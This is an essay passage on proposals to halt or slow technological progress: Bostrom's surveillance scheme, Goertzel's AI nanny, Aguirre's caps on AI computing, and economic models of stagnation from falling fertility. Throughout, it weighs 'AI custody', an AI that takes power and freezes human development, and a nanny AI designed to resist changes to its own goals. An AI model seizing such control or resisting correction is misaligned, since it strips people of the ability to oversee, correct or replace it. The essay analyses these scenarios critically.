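Bostrom rejects a general halt to technology as unrealistic. He says it would itself be an existential catastrophe because it would mean permanent stagnation. But he supports slowing the most dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For wider protection, he thinks the world would need extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance.

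He illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings and sends anything suspicious to human officers, who can question the wearer or dispatch the police. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Global governance would deal with the dangers that states pose and also make every state police its own people.

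With both in place, people could safely continue most research, so Bostrom's scheme is meant to do the opposite of freezing development. But he accepts that it could help despots suppress rebellion, and that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, political progress might end for good. He doesn't claim that the benefits outweigh these dangers, and he regards the hypothesis as an open question.

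### Steering technology instead of policing people

The astronomer Milan Ćirković thinks Bostrom treats invention as more random than it is. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he proposes that researchers map which technologies depend on which others, so that they can identify the catastrophically dangerous ones and avoid developing them. He compares this to the work of a car mechanic, who doesn't need to monitor every part of an engine because she knows what the main groups of parts do and which tend to fail.

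The mechanic has seen thousands of broken cars, but nobody has seen a civilization destroyed by a black ball. A map detailed enough to identify a black ball might also help people make one. Bostrom describes the same problem in his story of easy nuclear bombs, where a physicist can't persuade his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them what is dangerous. Mapping would be most useful for dangers that are already partly visible, such as engineered pathogens.

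Ćirković also warns that repression could create more people who want to destroy civilization. His example is Ye Wenjie in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. The mechanism is believable, though a novel isn't evidence of how often it happens. If surveillance doubled the number of would-be destroyers, the police would have to halve the share they fail to stop just to keep people as safe as before. Ćirković offers both ideas as additions to Bostrom's policies.

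Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, adds that danger depends partly on the order in which inventions arrive. A missile is less dangerous if someone has already built an effective shield. But there may be no defence against some technologies, such as a self-replicating machine that is easy to make and very hard to stop. The only protection might then be to suppress the branches of science that lead to them. That would justify narrow relinquishment, though it could still cover a good deal of chemistry.

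### A nanny for 200 years

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel doubted that people could slow technology down by themselves. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, suggested building an AI to do it for them while they worked out how to create a much more powerful and reliably friendly one. The nanny would be about as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would have worldwide surveillance and a huge force of robots, and its builders would give it seven main instructions:

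- Strongly resist changing its own goals.
- Strongly resist increasing its own intelligence quickly.
- Hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.
- Help to end disease, involuntary death and shortages of ordinary goods such as food and housing.
- Prevent the development of technologies that would threaten its other goals.
- Avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them beforehand.
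- Listen to thoughtful people who suggest that it has misunderstood its goals.

Goertzel's case for an AI nanny has five premises. People can't practically stop technology from advancing. As it advances, small groups can do more damage with fewer resources, and humans become less able to monitor them. A nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that would reliably create a good future on its own. The fifth premise, a value judgement, is that a permanent or very long limit on new technology is undesirable. Goertzel therefore wanted a deadline, although he called 200 years somewhat arbitrary.

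At the deadline, power would pass to another AI rather than back to humans. If nobody had learned how to build a friendly successor by then, Goertzel thought people might launch the nanny again for another couple of centuries. If they did this often enough, the temporary halt would become a very long one. If people learned how to build the successor after only 20 years, they would have to wait another 180, but the wait would harm them relatively little because the nanny would already have ended disease and involuntary death.

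The most serious objection is that a safe nanny might be almost as hard to build as a safe superintelligence. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon raised this objection in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), suggesting that the builders would have to solve most, if not all, of the same problems. They would still have to specify what they wanted and make sure the AI pursued it, and a mistake could be just as hard to reverse. Goertzel himself answered only "Oops" when he imagined a critic finding a fatal flaw after the launch.

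A commenter on *ben goertzel interviews michael anissimov* agreed with Goertzel that an AI nanny would probably take less understanding to build, because nobody would have to keep its goals stable while it redesigned itself. That would remove one hard problem, but people still couldn't check the reasoning of a machine so much more intelligent than they are, just as apes couldn't check a person's. Goertzel assumed that the builders would write the nanny's goals into it explicitly, and conceded that it might be harder to control if they poorly understood how it worked. Today's leading AI systems fit that harder case, because they are neural networks and their builders poorly understand how they work.

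### Stopping short of superintelligence

A newer proposal, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), calls on governments to prevent AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once, and above all superintelligence. Aguirre would start by capping the computing used to train an AI at 10^27 operations and its running speed at 10^20 operations per second. Very few companies make the necessary chips, so governments could enforce the caps through those companies and through locks built into the hardware. Developers of dangerous systems would also be liable for any harm, even if nobody could prove they had been careless.

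This would not freeze human development. People could keep studying physics, biology and ethics, and they could use what Aguirre calls Tool AI, which lacks at least one of the three dangerous properties or stays under strict human control. One of his examples is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and took about a hundred-thousandth as much computing as GPT-4. He would also let later generations build more powerful AI once they understand it well enough.

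Aguirre expects Tool AI to give people almost everything they want, but he admits that cures for all diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost". He argues that waiting is still better, because people can build superintelligence later but can't undo a disaster. His argument is right about humanity's future, but many people alive today would die before the benefits arrived.

Mathematical results from 2026 suggest that Aguirre's caps could slow science more than he expected. Alpöge used Claude, a general-purpose model, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI's Astra, another general-purpose model, supplied the main ideas of the spanning-tree algorithm. If the caps had excluded those models, specialized tools might have taken much longer to produce the same results. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of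 technological progress in a few years.

If superintelligence would take five years to produce that century of progress and people with permitted tools would take 50, the ban would delay it by 45 years. About 1.8 billion people would die of ageing during the delay, assuming that ageing kills about 41 million a year and that the century's progress would have included a cure. Over a million-year future in which welfare rises from 1 to 10, the delay would reduce total value by only about 0.004%. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive could therefore oppose the ban, while someone who cares equally about all future people could accept it for even a small reduction in the risk of extinction.

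Keeping the ban narrow would also become harder. Aguirre cites a finding that the computing needed to recognize images equally well falls 2.5-fold each year. If the computing needed for the most capable AIs fell at that rate, a system that took 10^27 operations in 2025 would take about 10^23 in 2035. As governments lowered the cap to match, inspectors who once watched a few large companies might eventually have to watch ordinary computers.

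### How the human plans compare with AI custody

The table compares the proposals as their authors describe them, and fills in likely consequences where they don't discuss a point.

| Plan | Who consents | How narrow it is | Who can repeal it | Who learns during the pause | What later generations can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy's relinquishment, in Wired | States, by treaty | Covers dangerous work in three broad fields | States | Researchers outside the banned fields | Renegotiate |
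| McKibben's limits | Voters | Covers inheritable genetic changes and other radical technologies | Voters, though he wants a lasting limit | Researchers in conventional science and medicine | Vote again |
| Kurzweil's fine-grained version | Scientists and regulators | Covers specific designs | Scientists and regulators | Nearly everyone | Revise the rules |
| Bostrom's policing | Governments, or one dominant power | Covers mainly acts of mass destruction | The authorities, unless one faction captures them | Nearly everyone | Reform it, if the authorities let them |
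| Goertzel's nanny | The world's governments, or whoever builds it first | Covers anything that threatens its goals | Nobody, before its deadline | People, under its protection | Wait for the next AI |
| Aguirre's gates | Governments, starting with the US and China | Covers one class of AI | Governments | People, with AI tools | Keep or lift the ban |
| AI custody | Nobody, or the people who let it take power | Depends on the custodian | The custodian | The custodian, and people if it allows | Only what the custodian allows |

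Goertzel's nanny is a form of AI custody once it is running. The majority could restrain it by objecting only as long as it heeded their objections. Even if every government agreed to launch it, people would be using their last free decision to give up control. If one group launched it secretly, most of humanity would not have consented.

### Does choice make the difference?

A freeze that humans choose can be much broader than one an AI imposes. H.F.'s preferred world without advanced AI would also rule out uploading and any major life extension, so everyone would die within about 100 years of birth. Tegmark's Gatekeeper AI forbids only a rival superintelligence. People in H.F.'s world would have chosen their limits, but they might lose far more of their development than people under the Gatekeeper.

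The longer a halt lasts, the smaller the share of people living under it who consented to it. Even if all ten billion people alive at the start of a million-year freeze voted for it, they would be fewer than one in ten thousand of the 125 trillion or so who lived under it. McKibben worries that genetic engineering would take choices away from every later generation, but a permanent ban on it would also do that.

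Later generations would have a real choice only if they could end the freeze. If each 30-year generation had an independent 5% chance of repealing it, the freeze would have about an 18% chance of lasting 1,000 years and almost no chance of lasting 10,000. People who grew up under it might be less willing to repeal it, as Hanson fears, but unlike people in custody, they would not need an AI's permission.

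Surveillance could take that power away without anyone planning it. A government that can stop a terrorist from mixing chemicals can probably also stop a reformer from organizing a protest. Bostrom suggests requiring several independent groups to approve any use of the system, which would help as long as the groups stayed independent. Otherwise, a freeze that began with a vote could end up like Tegmark's 1984 scenario, with rules that nobody can change. If people also learned to like those rules, the freeze would be what Ord calls a "desired dystopia."

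Letting people leave can sometimes do more to make a freeze fair than a majority vote can. Ćirković describes Karl Schroeder's novel *Lady of Mazes*, in which people choose among communities and "tech locks" keep each community at its own level of technology. Under such a system, children who grew up without modern medicine could move somewhere that had it. But the system would not protect people from a technology that threatened everyone, because one community's experiment could kill the others.

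A worldwide ban on such a technology needs some other way to end. If it expired automatically after 50 years, it could not bind people long after the generation that passed it had died, but a deadlocked parliament might let it lapse while the technology was still dangerous. Lander's version, which lasts until people repeal it, guards better against such a lapse. But it is also easier to turn into a permanent freeze, because its supporters need only prevent a vote.

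## Would human progress have stalled anyway?

If human development were about to stall anyway, an AI custodian that froze it would take very little from people. Economists have found two reasons to expect progress to slow. Each advance seems to need more researchers than the last, and the world may soon have fewer people to do the research.

### More researchers for the same progress

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple equation:

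growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" divides the rate at which a technology improved by the estimated number of researchers working on it. A headcount would miss spending on equipment, so the paper divides research budgets by a scientist's wage to get the number of scientists the money could have hired.

For about 50 years, the number of transistors that fit on a computer chip doubled roughly every two years. By 2014, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in 1971, so research productivity fell by about 7% a year. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, which disputes what these figures mean, reports that yields of major US crops grew by a steady 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while research effort grew between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. In medicine, Bloom and his co-authors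 found that each clinical trial or scientific paper was saving fewer years of life than before. Across the whole US economy, research effort has grown 20-fold since the 1930s, but productivity has grown more slowly.

Clancy's *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review for the OECD, found few exceptions to this pattern. Basic science shows some signs of it too. Before the 1970s, nearly 90% of science Nobel Prizes went to discoveries published in the previous 20 years, and the share is now closer to 50%.

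Critics mostly accept the data but question how research productivity is measured. Bloom and colleagues count research as less productive unless the same effort keeps producing the same *percentage* gain. Clancy gives the example of US corn. Between 1980 and 2008, a roughly constant research effort added about 1.5 bushels per acre every year. Because yields rose from about 100 bushels to about 150, the same annual gain fell from 1.5% of the yield to 1%. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* makes the same objection about chips. After 25 doublings, they are more than 30 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so it is hardly surprising that the next doubling takes more people than the first did.

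The better measure depends on what progress is for. If welfare rises with the logarithm of income, incomes must grow by a constant percentage for people's lives to keep improving at the same pace, so Bloom's measure is the right one. If the aim is to feed people, the number of bushels added matters more than the percentage increase.

Another objection is that progress comes mainly from inventing new kinds of technology. Breeders may have found it harder and harder to produce faster horses, for example, but engineers built cars. The figures for medicine weaken this objection, because they cover antibiotics, chemotherapy and gene therapy together and still show a decline.

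*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) measures ideas by counting patents rather than inferring them from growth. Over 45 years of data on US firms, the average number of patents per unit of research rose, but a given increase in patents came with less firm growth than it used to. According to Asterisk, an earlier version of the study found that firms were producing three times as many breakthrough patents per research dollar as in 1977. Breakthrough patents are those that differ from earlier patents but resemble later ones. Asterisk attributes the weaker growth to markets, where less productive firms have kept customers that better firms would once have won.

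Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, since firms also file them to keep rivals out. But if Fort and colleagues are even partly right, some of the slowdown comes from how economies use ideas, and governments could address that. Clancy also lists possible causes within science, such as an ageing workforce and too much attention to citations, which are easier to change than natural limits on discovery.

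Perhaps growth was never exponential. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, finds that productivity rises by roughly the same amount each year, and that the size of that yearly increase changed only in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, in *Is Growth Additive?*, find strong evidence for additive growth in US data. Incomes would take 900 years to increase tenfold if they rose each year by 1% of today's level, compared with about 230 years if they grew by 1% a year, compounded.

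A slowdown like this hardly changes the loss from a million-year freeze, because even slow progress would eventually reach the highest level possible. The loss would be small only if, without the freeze, progress would have more or less stopped at a low level.

### How a shrinking population could stop progress

Charles Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, describes how that might happen. Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, observed that standard theories of growth assume a constant or growing population, and asked what they imply if the population shrinks. In one of his models, knowledge grows each year at the rate

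α × *N*^λ × *A*^(−β).

- *A* is the stock of knowledge. Income per person rises with it.
- *N* is the number of people, any of whom might have an idea.
- α is a constant that sets how productive people are at research.
- λ is how much extra people help. If it is 1, twice as many people make knowledge grow twice as fast. If it is lower, some of them duplicate each other's work.
- β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is 3, doubling the stock of knowledge cuts the growth rate that the same people can achieve to an eighth.

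Suppose the population falls at a constant rate η, and call today's growth rate of knowledge *g*. The algebra is easiest if one follows *A*^β instead of *A*. It increases each year by β × α × *N*^λ, which no longer depends on how much people already know. Today that increase is β × *g* times the present value of *A*^β, and it shrinks at the rate λη as the population falls. A stream that starts at some size and shrinks at a constant rate forever adds up to its starting size divided by that rate. All future increases together therefore come to βg/(λη) times the present value of *A*^β. Adding this to what people have now and taking the βth root gives the final stock of knowledge, where *A*₀ is today's:

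*A*₀ × (1 + βg/(λη))^(1/β).

Studies of research productivity suggest that β is about 3 if λ is 1. If knowledge now grows by 1% a year and the population falls by 1% a year, the stock of knowledge eventually levels off at 4^(1/3), or about 1.59 times today's. Half of that 59% gain would come in the first 50 years. With Jones's other pair of estimates, a β of 2 and a λ of 0.75, the total gain is about 91%.

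This would make a freeze look almost harmless. If a tenfold rise in income adds 0.2 to welfare, as in an earlier example, a 59% rise adds only 0.04. A freeze at today's level would then lower each person's welfare by about 4%.

But Jones calls this outcome the "Empty Planet", because the population never stops shrinking. Eight billion people declining by 1% a year would be down to the last person in about 2,300 years. They and their descendants would live a total of about 800 billion years, whereas a custodian that kept eight billion people alive for a million years would preserve 10,000 times as many years of life. If the Empty Planet were the alternative, custody would save humanity from dying out.

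The model predicts a lasting plateau only if the population shrinks until no one is left. If the population stopped shrinking at any level above zero, *A*^β would again rise by the same amount every year, and knowledge would grow without limit, though ever more slowly. If the decline ended after about 200 years with a billion people left, knowledge would reach about 3.5 times today's level after 10,000 years and more than 15 times after a million.

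### How far fertility has fallen

A population stays level in the long run if women have an average of about 2.1 children each. The worldwide figure is nearer 2.2 because more children die young in poor countries. *Historic Low Fertility Rate in the United States* (Chamie, 2026) reports that the US rate has fallen to a record low of 1.6. A new paper by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick concludes that in 2026 humanity as a whole is probably below replacement for the first time. Its abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), reports that fertility is falling most steeply in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women. Of the 236 national trends the two economists estimated, 219 are downward and none is levelling off.

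*Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports a forecast that the world's population will peak at about 9 billion around 2056. The United Nations' 2024 projections, as presented by IFFS, a federation of fertility societies, put the peak at 10.3 billion in 2084. Part of the gap arises because mothers in 37 countries recently had about 9% fewer babies than the UN had projected.

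The table applies Jones's formula to several fertility rates, with a β of 3, a λ of 1 and 30 years between generations. Each calculation assumes the whole world keeps that rate forever.

| Births per woman | Yearly fall in population | Population left after 300 years | Final knowledge, compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0.3% | 37% | 2.2 times |
| 1.6 (the US now) | 0.9% | 7% | 1.6 times |
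| 1.3 | 1.6% | 0.8% | 1.4 times |
| 0.87 (Singapore in 2025) | 2.9% | 0.01% | 1.3 times |

Nobody knows whether such rates would last for even a century. *Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2023) includes scenarios in which fertility recovers. In these, each century of delay at 1.6 births per woman cuts the size at which the population settles by about 60%.

Two of those researchers, Dean Spears and Michael Geruso, wrote a book about the prospect, *After the Spike* (2025). They argue that a smaller population would be worse off, partly because people benefit from one another's discoveries. They reject any attempt to force women to have children, and want societies to make raising children easier. They also report that no country where women's average lifetime births fell below 1.9 has since returned to replacement level.

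Money alone has not solved the problem of low fertility. Singapore has committed about US$5.5 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives in its 2026 financial year, but its fertility rate has fallen from 1.24 to 0.87 in a decade. South Korea's has risen for two years and is still only about 0.8.

There is still a reasonable case for recovery. American women went from having a little over two children each in the 1930s to more than three and a half in the late 1950s, which few demographers had foreseen. Jones mentions that natural selection, or its cultural equivalent, may eventually favour groups that have large families, such as ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel. If a group that makes up 1% of the population grew by 2% a year while everyone else declined by 1%, it would be the majority in about 150 years. That assumes its children stay in the group and keep having large families, and many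 might not. But humanity would die out only if low fertility persisted in every group for thousands of years. A cure for ageing would also greatly slow the decline.

Jones modeled a society that chooses the birth rate that is best for everyone, counting the ideas that extra people contribute. If it adopts this policy early enough, population, knowledge and income all grow indefinitely. If it waits too long, the population keeps shrinking even under the best policy. By then, a small population has inherited so much knowledge that one more person's ideas would add very little, so people could still have more children but would no longer find it worthwhile.

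### Stagnation as it looked in 2022

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), published a few months before ChatGPT's release, William MacAskill argued that falling research productivity and falling fertility together made a long stagnation a serious risk. Earlier periods of rapid discovery, such as those in ancient Greece and the medieval Islamic world, had faded, and he thought the modern one might too.

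He worried more about danger than about lost income. He compared humanity to someone climbing a sheer cliff without a rope, who will eventually tire and fall if she stops halfway. A civilization that stalled after learning to engineer plagues, but before developing good defences against them, would risk such a plague every year it stood still.

MacAskill saw that AI capable of research could prevent the stagnation. Nobody could say then whether it would arrive in time, and that uncertainty is now the most dated part of his argument.

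### When machines join the researchers

If AI does research that would otherwise take *M* people, the growth of knowledge in Jones's model depends on *N* + *M* instead of *N* alone. Even a fixed *M* would avoid the Empty Planet result, because the research workforce would no longer shrink towards zero. If *M* grows at a constant rate *r*, knowledge eventually grows at the rate λ*r*/β.

*From AGI to ASI* estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a constant budget would pay for four times as many AI researchers each year as the year before. With a β of 3, the stock of knowledge would eventually grow by about 59% a year (a factor of 4^(1/3)). The shrinking human population in Jones's example could only ever add about that much in total.

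That is not a reliable forecast, because it assumes that costs keep falling this fast and that AI can replace people in every part of research. AI has already gone a long way towards replacing them in mathematics and theoretical computer science. OpenAI's AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026, Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November, and the proof checker Lean verified both proofs. Those fields need little besides thought and computing, whereas crop breeders have to wait for plants to grow and drug trials need patients.

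How much a shortage of people matters depends on whether AI can make up for it. Suppose research input is *M*^*s* × *N*^(1 − *s*), where *M* is the number of AI researchers, *N* is the number of human researchers, and *s* is the weight of AI's contribution. If *s* is 0.1 and the population falls by 1% a year, total input still grows if the number of AI researchers rises by more than 9% a year. But if every project needs a fixed number of people, extra AI can't help beyond a certain point. Even then, societies could draw on people who would otherwise never get the chance to do research. Axios' *How economic growth can endure as population growth slows* (2021) suggests that better policies on education and opportunity could keep new ideas coming. Tripling the share of people who do research would offset a 1% yearly decline for about 110 years.

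A larger research workforce may also raise incomes less than it adds to knowledge. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that having many AI researchers is what the world needs if Bloom and colleagues are right about the cause of the slowdown, but if Fort and colleagues are right, many of the new ideas could go unused until markets work better.

AI makes custody possible, but it also makes progress much less likely to end for lack of researchers. An AI strong enough to take over the world could almost certainly do research too, so wherever custody is possible, a shortage of researchers would probably not have stopped progress without it. A freeze imposed by an AI should therefore be compared with a world that has equally capable AI but where people remain free to develop, rather than with the Empty Planet. People in that world might still not understand what AI discovered,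 but that is a separate problem.

It is still uncertain whether human progress would have stalled without the freeze, but the expected loss from freezing it is large even if stalling was fairly likely. Suppose free people have an even chance of stalling at a welfare of 1.2 or reaching 10. Their expected welfare is 5.6, so a permanent freeze at 1 destroys 82% of it. If the chance of stalling is 90%, the freeze still destroys 52%.

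### A stall that nobody enforces

Living standards might look the same for centuries whether a custodian stopped progress or it stopped on its own. But if it stopped on its own, nobody would punish people for trying to restart it. They could reform their universities, pay parents more, break up monopolies, or found a town where large families are normal. They could also study why progress stopped, whereas people under Tegmark's Gatekeeper may never learn that anything is holding them back.

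Many societies can try independently to resume progress, and only one has to succeed. Suppose each of 200 countries has a 1% chance per generation of finding a way. The chance that none of them does is about 13% after one generation and about two in a billion after ten. If the whole world shared a single culture, with only one 1% chance per generation, it would have a 90% chance of still being stalled after ten generations. MacAskill likewise thought a more uniform world could stagnate for longer.

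A stall that nobody directs can still be hard to end. Each couple that has one child may be making a sensible choice, and no single person can change the overall birth rate. Slow economic growth might also make people less generous to one another, and so less willing to pay for reforms that mostly help the next generation. An enforced freeze is easier to end in one respect, since a custodian could lift it with a single decision, but the people living under it have no way to make that decision themselves.

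### When could an undirected stall become permanent?

Progress could stall if people lost knowledge as fast as they gained it. Jones cites the economist Michael Kremer's observation that technology in Tasmania declined over thousands of years, while the small population of nearby Flinders Island died out. Modern societies store knowledge far better, but a manual is not much use when nobody has the skill to follow it. With forgetting, Jones's model produces a lasting plateau without anyone enforcing it. If people forget 0.1% of what they know each year, and β is 3 and λ is 1, a billion people would level off at only about 8% more knowledge than people have today, and eight billion at a little over twice today's level.

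Humanity could also go extinct before it recovered from a stall. Someone might release a plague, or the population might shrink until a bad century killed everyone who was left. MacAskill feared that a stall could become permanent in this way.

A stall may be most likely to become permanent if somebody enforces it. A government that blamed technology for falling birth rates might ban the research that could restart progress, and a worldwide ban on advanced AI, whatever its other merits, would make progress depend on population size again. An ageing society short of workers might instead hand so much of its research, policing and administration to AI that it could no longer take them back. If those AIs were then no longer accountable to anyone, an unintended stall would have led to AI custody.
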